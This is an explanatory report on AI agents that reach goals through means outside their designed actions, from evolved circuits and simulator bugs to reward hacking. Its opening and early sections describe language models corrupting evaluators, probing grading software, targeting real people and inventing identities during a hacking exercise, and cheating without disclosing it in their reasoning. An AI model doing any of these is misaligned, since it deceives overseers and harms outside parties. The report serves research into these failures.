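# When AI agents built for a narrow set of actions find means outside it

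## What it means for an agent to act outside its designed action set

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal or a score. It can be a program that plays a video game, the controller of a robot, or a language model that types commands into a computer. Its builders normally decide in advance which actions it can take, such as which buttons it can press or which commands it can issue. Sometimes an agent reaches its goal by means its builders never counted as an action, such as exploiting a bug in a simulator or reading a file that happened to be within reach. The literature has no single name for such cases, so this report uses the term *breakout*. They go back at least to the 1990s, when researchers who evolved electronic circuits found that some of them relied on physical effects nobody had planned for. In July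 2026, as Rogero recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), models built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test sets, apparently to cheat on tests they had to take.

### A grid, four moves and a computer

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of toy worlds, each a grid of at most ten cells by ten. The agent occupies one cell. At each step it picks left, right, up or down and moves one cell in that direction, unless a wall blocks it. Several worlds contain a goal cell worth 50 points. The agent loses one point per step, and an attempt lasts at most 100 steps.

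The *environment* is the world the agent acts on, here the board and everything on it. A *state* is a full description of that world at one moment. An *action* is one of the four moves, and the *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step. Mathematically, this is a Markov decision process, with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward function R. An agent trained by reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour through trial and error to increase its total reward. Leike and colleagues expressed what the designers want from the agent as a separate function, R\*, and hid it from the agent so that they could see where high reward did not match good behaviour.

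The *simulator* is the program that holds the board in memory and works out the next state. The *evaluator*, also called the grader or scorer, is whatever scores the agent's work. It can be a program, another model or a person. In a gridworld, the evaluator may be a few lines of the simulator's own code.

Language models need more software around them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the same gridworlds to them as text. The prompt identifies the model as the letter A on the grid, lists four "admissible actions", and asks for a reply with one field for thoughts and one for a move. Software has to send that prompt, read the reply and move the letter. The software that gives a model tools, instructions and a place to run is the *harness*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness,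 which assigns tasks, records the steps and grades the results. One complete attempt at a task is a *run* (Anthropic calls it a trial), and its full record is the *transcript*. If the agent can execute commands, its builders usually put it in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what it can access.

### Two action sets

The *designed action set* contains the actions the builders meant the agent to have. On the grid, there are four, each with the effect the rules give it. The *effective action set* is everything the agent can bring about through the channels it has, whether or not the builders intended it.

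An agent's actions may have effects in a running program that are not in its written design. Suppose an agent in a game has four buttons, including "up". Pressing "up" runs code that looks up the agent's position in memory, checks for a wall, writes a new position and changes a running total. If the programmer forgot the wall check along the top edge, an agent that moves up from there may write its position into memory that belongs to something else, conceivably the score. The agent still has only four buttons, but one of them now has an effect that the game's rules don't include.

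Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game through a particular sequence of ordinary actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) extrapolates from this bug to an agent that uses it to set its own score. The paper labels the example "partially real" because the bug exists but the agent is hypothetical.

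Let x be the full state of the computer, including every file and byte of memory, and let s = f(x) be the board as the designers picture it. Their rules specify what each move does to s, but the machine computes what it does to x, which is much larger. Two machine states can show the same board and still differ in a file that matters ten steps later. A sequence of moves can also lead to an x that no single move reaches.

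Reinforcement learning theory mostly leaves out the possibility that an agent acts outside its designed action set. Leike and colleagues call the standard assumption "dualistic" because it strictly separates the agent from its environment and lets them interact only through a fixed interface of actions and observations. A real agent is a program on a computer that is itself part of the environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is made of the same stuff as it, and has no well-defined input and output channels. Designers tend to specify an agent like Alexei, but the agent they run is at least partly like Emmy.

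In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the problem underlying simulator exploits as "a failure of abstraction", and they expect it to occur outside simulators too. Their example is a system for optimising road traffic whose designers assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

A language model's designed action set can be defined by a single sentence. The four admissible moves in the text gridworld, for example, are words in a prompt. The model can write anything in reply, and only the code that reads the reply determines what happens next. A model with a command line can do even more outside its designed set, because a tool meant for running tests may also open every file that the account has permission to read. In a rich domain, one whose possible strategies nobody can search fully or bound from its known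 rules, no list of effective actions will be complete, though information theory offers a measure, called empowerment, of how far an agent's actions can influence later states.

### The boat race, and why it is not a breakout

An agent can defeat its designers' purpose using only the actions it was given. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used that score as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet scored on average 20 percent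 higher than human players.

Leike and colleagues rebuilt the situation on a grid. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. Stepping off the tile and back on takes two moves and loses 2 points, so each repetition nets 1 point and 100 steps bring in about 50. The hidden performance measure counts clockwise movement minus counter-clockwise movement, so these back-and-forth moves cancel out to zero.

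The designers had provided every move in both versions, and every move worked as the rules specified. The targets in the lagoon were supposed to reappear. This behaviour is *specification gaming*, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Some writers use *reward hacking* as a synonym. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term only for exploitation of the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism, which makes it specification gaming aimed at the score.

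Suppose an agent opens the file holding its score and writes in a higher number. This too is specification gaming, because it satisfies the letter of the objective but not its intent. It is also a breakout, because editing the file was never in the agent's designed action set. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies a general form of this case by giving a language model write access to the environment that evaluates it, so that the model can corrupt the evaluator and collect high scores whether or not its solution is correct.

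An agent can also break out without gaming its objective. It might attempt a forbidden action and be blocked, and so meet no objective, literal or intended. Or it might deliver exactly the result its users asked for by using a password they never meant it to have.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *AI Finds A Way*, their collection of anecdotes. They separate agents that exploit a flawed score while staying within the intended mechanics from agents that exploit weaknesses in the environment, but they admit that the distinction is fuzzy. In one ambiguous case, agents learning to fight small battles in StarCraft II discovered that if they ran out of the area controlled by the training software, the game's built-in computer player took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an environmental weakness because the researchers fixed it by changing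 the area's boundary. They write that it would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had added a penalty to the reward instead.

That makes the label depend on the repair, which seems wrong. A steadier test is whether someone who knew only the rules, as the designers would have explained them, could have foreseen the behaviour as a legal option. Such a person could have foreseen the lagoon behaviour but not the handover in StarCraft, which was a property of the software wrapped around the game. The test also gives a sensible answer for admired surprises. Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo astonished experts, but anyone who knew the rules could have seen that it was legal.

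The test still relies on knowing what the designers intended, and they seldom write all of it down. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, when given the task of booking a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the evaluation as written, but its solution was better for the customer than the one the evaluation's designers had found. Whether the loophole belonged to the designed action set depends on what the designers intended, which a transcript alone may not show.

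### Four routes

Breakouts differ in what the agent exploits. Four routes cover most known cases, though a single run can use several.

An agent can exploit *flaws in the simulator or the physical medium*. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The simulator allowed movement that real physics does not. In physical hardware, an agent can similarly exploit effects its designers did not account for, such as radio waves from a neighbouring computer.

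Nothing has to malfunction for an agent to use *interfaces that are available but not meant for the use the agent makes of them*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents in a hacking exercise internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of them used the connection to target real people and organisations. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. A sandbox is a technical barrier, whereas the designed action set depends on what the builders intended, so an agent can act outside that set without breaching any barrier. An agent can also escape a sandbox while staying within its designed action set, if escaping is its task in a security test.

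Another category is the *internals of the environment*, such as stored game states, configuration files, passwords, and answer keys left on the disk. These are parts of x that the designers did not think of as part of the world. An agent that reads or changes them is interacting directly with the system that runs the task.

The last route is *the evaluator itself*. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer, so an agent could in principle get at it. They distinguish tampering with the function from tampering with the information it receives. One of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds gives an example of tampering with the information. The agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and stepping into a bucket makes all of them look watered. Breakouts are a broader class than these two kinds of tampering, since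 the sliding robot changed neither its reward function nor the function's inputs.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists common behaviours in its hacking tests: searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target (including the machine the model was running on), and probing the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. Models often tried more than one method, occasionally within a single run.

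### Blind search and reasoned choice

An agent can find any of these routes in two ways. One is blind search, in which a training process varies the agent's behaviour and keeps what scores well. This is enough for the boat on the grid to find its exploit. Early in training it moves more or less at random, at some point it steps back on to an arrow and gets 3 points, and training makes that step more likely next time. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the same boat race, and its well-behaved agents had to be trained on the true objective because an agent trained on the arrow reward alone finds the exploit by itself. Such an agent doesn't need to represent a rule, a designer or a loophole. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about agents that piled up points in the dungeon game NetHack instead of trying to win it: the agents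 "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

A language model can instead find the route by reasoning. Rogero quotes reasoning from OpenAI models in training, where a model writes that the tests only check a returned value and concludes that it can skip the real work. He also cites the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which found that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

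Blind search usually needs many attempts and some reward along the way, so it tends to find exploits that an agent can reach by chance, and designers can often see the odd behaviour emerge during training. An agent that reasons can infer from general knowledge of computers that a grading script probably exists, and look for it on its first run in an unfamiliar system. Training can also turn a reasoned exploit into a habit because, as Rogero notes, it strengthens a model's tendency to cheat when the cheating succeeds. This makes transcripts hard to interpret. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about their cheating in their visible reasoning, so a missing rationale does not show that the agent found the exploit by accident.

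Neither way requires malice or a goal of the agent's own. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent has an instrumental goal (one pursued as a means to something else) to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Tampering with a score can meet both conditions without any malice. AISI likewise uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. It concluded that the agents in its July 2026 incident acted as they did to complete the task it had set them.

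But ignorance doesn't always explain these actions. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would count as cheating and then take it. In the July incident, an agent working on an assigned exercise invented identities to get a stranger to approve malicious code.

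## Evolved circuits that used physical effects nobody had planned for

Some of the earliest cases of blind search finding means outside the intended set occurred in electronic hardware. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex tried to design circuits by artificial evolution. A program generated random candidate circuits, measured how well each one did a job, bred new candidates from the better ones, and repeated this for many generations. The researchers loaded each candidate onto real hardware and measured its output, though such a search can also run entirely in a simulator. Some of the resulting circuits depended on physical effects that a circuit diagram would not show.

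### A tone discriminator

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire by writing bits to its memory. The chip had 64 by 64 cells, each of which could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours and pass the result on. He limited the evolutionary search to a 10 by 10 corner with one fixed input and one fixed output. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, specified each candidate circuit.

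The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a capacitor that charges at a known rate, but the circuit had neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and the periods of the two tones are about 100,000 times longer, so the circuit had to time slow signals using very fast parts, which many people thought was impossible.

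To score a candidate, a desktop computer configured the chip and played it ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. The score was proportional to

|k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|

so a circuit did well if its average output differed between the tones, whichever tone was the high one. The constants k₁ and k₂ were there to give a score of zero to a circuit that merely copied its input to its output. Without them, small measurement effects gave such circuits a slight advantage, and the search got stuck on them.

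The population started as 50 random strings. The best string of each generation passed unchanged into the next, and the other 49 were offspring of parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 random bit flips each. Testing one candidate took five seconds, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one roughly copied its input, with an added ripple faster than the chip's logic can switch, and its gates were no longer working as logic gates. By generation 2,550, the output waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", as Thompson put it. From about generation 4,100, the circuit's behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

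He then worked out which cells mattered. Tracing every wire that could lead to the output eliminated about half of the cells and wiring. Next, a program picked cells at random, froze each one's output at a constant value, and kept it frozen if the score did not drop. That left 32 cells unfrozen, some of which had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of these in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay. Freezing another, in the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, even though none of its neighbours used its output. He suspected that these cells influenced the others through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

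Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly over the whole ten-degree range it had experienced during evolution, centred on about 31°C. He also heated it to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. In each case, the output for one of the two tones flickered for a small fraction of the time. Retellings tend to make the circuit sound more fragile than this. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, says it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab.

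When the design was moved to a different region of the same chip, the best candidate's score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The paper doesn't report a test on a second chip, but later measurements suggest the circuit might have behaved differently on one. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four nominally identical modern chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 percent.

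Whether the tone discriminator counts as a breakout depends on whose intentions set the standard. The circuit did exactly what its experimenter asked, so it isn't specification gaming, and he had deliberately dropped the usual design rules so that the search could use the physics of the silicon. But the chip's designers meant it to provide logic functions and wires, and someone who knew it only in those terms could not have foreseen that a cell whose output isn't connected to anything would affect the circuit. By the designers' standard it is a breakout, though a welcome one.

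### An oscillator that was really a radio

The other experiment is harder to call a success. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular repeating signal, with a target frequency of 25 kHz. An oscillator normally gets its timing from a capacitor discharging through a resistor, but this one was meant to work without capacitors.

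The search worked on a board that Layzell had built, the "evolvable motherboard". Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, describes it as a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches that can connect plug-in components in some 10⁴²⁰ different ways. For the oscillator, the components were ten transistors. The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average strength of the output signal and f its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds, and k is a scaling constant. The second term is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. It applied only above 60 Hz, and below that a candidate scored just a.

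Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell added the term a to give the search somewhere to start. It rewarded signal strength, even when the signal was only noise. He also foresaw that mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain, might leak in from the surroundings, so he added the 60 Hz limit to keep the equipment from registering the hum as oscillation.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators with frequencies within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were probably amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

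A radio receiver needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, so that the faint voltage it picks up doesn't drain away. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage also rose when someone's hand came close, and fell again if that person was earthed. This confirms the high impedance, but not that the signal came from the computers, and the paper doesn't mention switching them off to check.

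The radio is specification gaming because the formula measured a signal's strength, frequency and steadiness but not its origin, so a signal from outside the circuit could satisfy it. It is also a breakout because the designed action set consisted of ways to connect ten transistors, but the effective one also included using an aerial to pick up radio waves in the room.

The genuine oscillators had hidden dependencies too. Swapping the transistors in one of them for nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30 percent. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When reloaded, they worked whether the iron was on or off, but they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order, which suggests that they needed some initial electrical charge. Layzell had earlier evolved a NOT gate, a circuit that outputs the opposite of its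 input. Its only path to 0 volts ran through the oscilloscope he was using to watch it, and the gate stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope.

### Why selection finds such effects

In the gridworld example, x was the full state of the machine and s = f(x) was the designers' picture of it. For a circuit, x includes every voltage, stray charge and electromagnetic field in and around the hardware, and s is a diagram of gates or transistors.

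The search does not use the function f. At each step, a string of bits sets the switches, and physics determines what happens to x. An instrument converts the output voltage into a number. A program then ranks the candidates by that number and copies the better strings with small changes.

Human designers can't work that way because, as Thompson points out, designing such a circuit on paper would mean solving coupled equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers instead divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts can interact. For example, a clock gives gate voltages time to settle before other parts of the circuit use them. Such restrictions make the circuit diagram a reliable guide to the hardware, and Thompson's experiment imposed none of them.

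Suppose a mutation alters a cell that connects to nothing, and this slightly changes the delay on a neighbouring wire through the power supply wiring. If the output now separates the two tones a little better, the score rises and the string is likely to have more offspring. A mutation that achieved the same result by adding a proper connection would raise the score by the same amount. Later mutations are tested in circuits that already contain the effect, so the design can come to depend on it.

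The evaluator has to reward very small improvements for this to work. Thompson's earlier attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, failed. The integrator registered much finer differences. In the oscillator experiment, the reward for signal strength also gave credit for small improvements. It made it possible for a radio to evolve, because a circuit that amplified noise was already partway to being a receiver.

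Dharna and colleagues go further, arguing that if a system can reach its goal by going outside its intended sandbox, "it will do so". The oscillator runs don't support a claim that strong, since half of them produced a working oscillator with the same radio waves in the room. Selection favours the best-scoring candidate available, which may or may not be the unintended solution. But as the soldering iron shows, even a circuit that does the intended job may do it by unintended means.

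### What a simulation would have excluded

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible for a simulated search to invent a new kind of sensor. The programmer has to specify in advance how each outside influence affects the circuit, and leave out any that seem irrelevant to keep the simulation fast enough to use. Someone simulating ten transistors would have had no reason to include the computers across the room.

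Once an effect is known, it may be easy to add to a simulation. When Layzell represented the oscilloscope as a resistance, the simulated version of the circuit that relied on it worked too. But for other circuits, the researchers couldn't say exactly what to model, even after the circuits had been built. A simulation of the evolved oscillators did not oscillate, although it included all the stray capacitance they expected. They also report that the tone discriminator's timing relied on a subtle analogue property of the chip, "possibly parasitic capacitance" (unintended storage of charge between conductors).

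Simulation would therefore have prevented the radio, but it would also have prevented the tone discriminator, which worked with 32 cells and no clock. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon, though he admitted that the claim was "always open to attack from genius designers". Simulated designs can also fail when someone builds them. Layzell gives the example of a common transistor whose current gain most simulations set at 350, while real ones range from 200 to 800. A search can also exploit errors in the simulator, as has happened with simulated creatures and game-playing programs.

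Evolving circuits on real hardware also has drawbacks. The circuits are hard to analyse and may not transfer to another chip. The tone discriminator worked over a range of about ±5°C, compared with about ±60°C for most commercial chips. As a compromise, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would lose points. This would remove dependencies on anything that varied between the set-ups, but not on anything they shared, such as an oscilloscope attached to each.

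### Whether a search can discover anything

People who describe these experiments often write as if the search were scheming. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reported that the radio circuit "cheated", and quoted the NASA engineer Jason Lohn as saying that "evolution is sneaky". This language is arguably only figurative. A genetic algorithm has no concept of a gate or a radio wave, and the finished circuit is even less of an agent, since it only conducts electricity. On this view, nothing was discovered until a researcher looked at the oscilloscope and worked out what was happening.

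This seems right as a point about cognition. The algorithm fits a thin definition of an agent, because it tries configurations, receives scores and uses them to choose what to try next, but that doesn't give it any understanding. Bird and Layzell call the radio "epistemically autonomous", meaning that the experimenter did not specify the channels through which it gets information from the world. A device can meet that condition without understanding anything. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about intentions or deception, or about how often a language model would do something similar.

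They do show that a breakout requires none of those things. It requires a search, feedback from the real medium, and an effect that the designers' model omits but the search can reach in small, rewarded steps.

The same conditions have arisen in other devices and other laboratories. In 1958 the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated a device with electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, in which iron threads grew where the current was strongest. He rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, and in about half a day trained the device to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. *Evolution in Materio* reports a tone discriminator evolved in a liquid crystal display, though not every attempt succeeded. The paper assumes that the discriminator relied on capacitance inside the display.

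Work on evolving FPGA circuits stalled for a time because, according to Whitley and colleagues, the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip and the industry stopped publishing what each configuration bit does. After engineers reverse-engineered the configuration format of a modern chip, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* replicated his experiment and again produced a working tone discriminator.

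## Simulated creatures and game players that exploited simulator bugs

The evolved circuits exploited real physics that their designers had not accounted for. In a simulator, the physics is a program, and a search can exploit its programmers' mistakes and shortcuts. The best-known case is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI built in 2019. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted that their agents would chase, hide and build forts, but not that some would ride around on boxes.

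### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates how objects move and collide. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed rooms and walls. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

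An agent had three kinds of action and could combine them in a single step. It could *move*, applying a force to push its own body or a torque to turn it. It could *grab*, which attached it to the nearest object while the action stayed on. It could also *lock* an object in place, and only its own team could then unlock it.

After the preparation phase, the hiders received a reward of 1 at each step if they were all out of sight, and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. An agent that went too far outside the play area received a penalty of 10. Agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

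The agents trained against copies of themselves. At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders pushed boxes together and locked them to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp up to a shelter and jump in. Ten million games later, the hiders used the preparation phase to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. These counts are rounded, and with the default settings the agents took 132.3 million games to reach this fourth stage, a total of 31.7 billion frames and 34 hours of training.

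Baker and colleagues thought that would be the last stage, but after 380 million games the seekers were getting into the shelters again. A seeker would drag a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step on to the box and "surf" it across the floor to the shelter. In response, the hiders learned to lock every box before they started building.

### Why a box could carry its rider

The move action pushed on the agent's body whether or not the agent was touching the ground, and nothing received an equal push in the other direction. The grab action then tied the agent to the box beneath it. If the agent has mass m, the box has mass M, the force is F and we ignore friction with the floor, agent and box accelerate together at

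F / (m + M)

This would not work on a real box. A person standing on it can push only against the box, so the box would receive a force of −F while the person received F, and the two forces would cancel out.

Each of these design choices is reasonable on its own. Applying a force directly to the body is simpler than simulating legs, and an agent that grabs a box has to be able to move it. The choices cause trouble only when an agent stands on the box it has grabbed. Someone who knew only the rules of the game would have assumed that agents push off from the floor, so box surfing counts as a mild breakout.

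The agents found other flaws in the physics. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* reported that hiders permanently removed ramps by pushing them through the walls at a certain angle. According to Packt Hub, seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

Another strategy from the same project is harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues recount that the floor was endless in early versions, and that the hiders used their head start to pick up a movable wall and back away indefinitely, hidden behind it. Anyone who knew the floor was endless could have foreseen this, so it looks more like specification gaming than a breakout.

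In a variant of the game where the hiders had to protect food, Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and box them in. The researchers call this "completely surprising", but it required no error in the simulator's physics.

### Arithmetic that went wrong

Simulated creatures and machines had exploited such errors long before. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a 1997 case in which Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how hard to brake the drums. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately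 produced near-perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers.

The cause was an overflow. A computer stores a whole number in a fixed number of bits, and if a result needs more bits than that, the extra ones may simply disappear. Eight bits can hold the numbers 0 to 255. The next number, 256, needs a ninth bit, and without it the stored value is 0. In general, what remains is the remainder after division by 256:

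| True force | Stored force |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 |
| 250 | 250 |
| 256 | 0 |
| 260 | 4 |

If the penalty equals the stored force, a braking force of 260 scores much better than a force of 100. Feldt's simulator worked with larger numbers, but the effect was the same. Some controllers produced a force so large that the program recorded it as zero, and they got a perfect score for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft. The collection describes this as a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers become infinite when they overflow, so the wrap-around probably happened in an integer somewhere in the calculation.

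If a search had started with gentle braking and increased the force a little at a time, its scores would have kept getting worse up to 255, and it would probably have returned to gentler braking. Feldt's search succeeded quickly, which suggests that some of its early candidates already braked hard enough to cause the overflow.

Errors can also come from the way a simulator handles time. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, some of which had to swim. His simulator advanced in small steps and at first used Euler's method, which treats speed and acceleration as constant within each step. For a limb that swings back and forth without friction, this multiplies the energy at every step by

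1 + ω²h²

where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second. Suppose h is 0.01. A limb with ω = 1 gains about 1 percent in energy over one simulated second, which nobody would notice. A limb with ω = 10 gains about 170 percent. Sims's creatures learned to twitch small body parts very fast, and this free energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

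Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that set the length of its time steps automatically. It used longer steps for creatures with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that a creature's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a corrective force. By repeatedly sinking and being pushed out, the creatures vibrated across the floor.

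### A million points in Q\*bert

In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One evolved player won many of its games by moving to a square extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game.

The more famous example is Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s on eight Atari games. A neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable parameters received the screen image and chose joystick movements. In every round, the algorithm made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's parameters, had each play a game, and ranked them by score. A weighted average of the best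 50 became the next network. One training run took ten hours on 400 processors.

The researchers did three training runs per game, then played the game 30 times with each final network. The three Q\*bert networks had average scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. For comparison, the researchers also ran a more specialised evolution strategy developed at OpenAI, which averaged between 4,300 and 12,775.

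The best network completed the first level and then began jumping around, apparently at random. The platforms started to blink, the game stayed on the first level, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game behaved this way.

One training run in three found the bug, and the resulting network triggered it in only eight of its 30 test games. Those eight games account for its high average score, and it scored low in the other 22. The same network played all 30 games, which differed only in a short, random period of inactivity at the start.

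*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* adds that even the original developers of *Q\*bert* had not known of the bug after decades of play, though they had worked on a different version. TechSpot's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* reports that one of them, who programmed the arcade original, said he couldn't really comment on ports to other machines, so his not knowing of the bug is weak evidence that it was well hidden.

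The algorithm found a second odd strategy in Q\*bert, in which the agent repeatedly lures an enemy into following it off the edge. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points from the enemy's death to win one back. If so, the strategy is legal play for points, much like the boat race. The later collection, which lists Chrabaszcz among its authors, instead attributes the strategy to a known bug that stops the game from counting the lost life.

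### Why the learner cannot tell a bug from a law

A simulator can have bugs that make the results of an action differ from what its designers intended. An agent trained in the simulator learns only from the results the program computes, and nothing labels the buggy ones as errors. The behaviour that earns the most reward in the simulator may depend on these bugs.

A person who saw a box glide across the floor with a passenger on top would recognise a glitch from their experience of other boxes. An agent trained from scratch in a single simulator has no other physics to compare it with and, as Dharna and colleagues write, is "bound only by what is actually implemented".

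The agent still has to come across the flaw. Suppose its current behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance per game of triggering one. In 10,000 games, the chance of this happening at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000

or about 1 percent. In 380 million games, it will happen about 380 times. The chance per game also changes as the agent learns. A seeker that can't yet climb a ramp will hardly ever find itself on top of a box, which helps explain why surfing appeared so late.

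The variety of situations also affects what agents discover. All six stages emerged when Baker and colleagues randomised the rooms, objects and starting positions, but only two emerged with no walls and everything else fixed. A better search can also find loopholes that a weaker one misses. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon of NetHack. One agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so that nearby monsters kept changing their appearance. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole. The researchers suspected that theirs did because it used a language model's judgements of progress to guide exploration.

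Finding a flaw changes an agent's behaviour only if exploiting it earns more reward than the alternatives. A seeker that surfs into a shelter with 50 steps left, and keeps a hider in view, gets a reward of 1 instead of −1 on each of those steps. In the Q\*bert experiment, the algorithm used only the ranks of the networks' scores, so the top network contributed about 8 percent of the weighted average whether it won by ten points or by a million, though a huge score did guarantee first place.

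Agents may also give up an exploit when playing as intended earns more reward. In Minecraft, OpenAI's agents found that a quick sequence of clicks made an item appear in their inventory without their crafting it. The reward function counted the item, but the agents couldn't use it to make anything else. Agents that had first studied the opening minutes of human games learned to craft properly instead of relying on this trick. According to Dharna and colleagues, once an agent can reliably earn the larger rewards that real tools make possible, it will abandon the trick because the trick can't lead to those rewards.

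### Finding the flaws and repairing them

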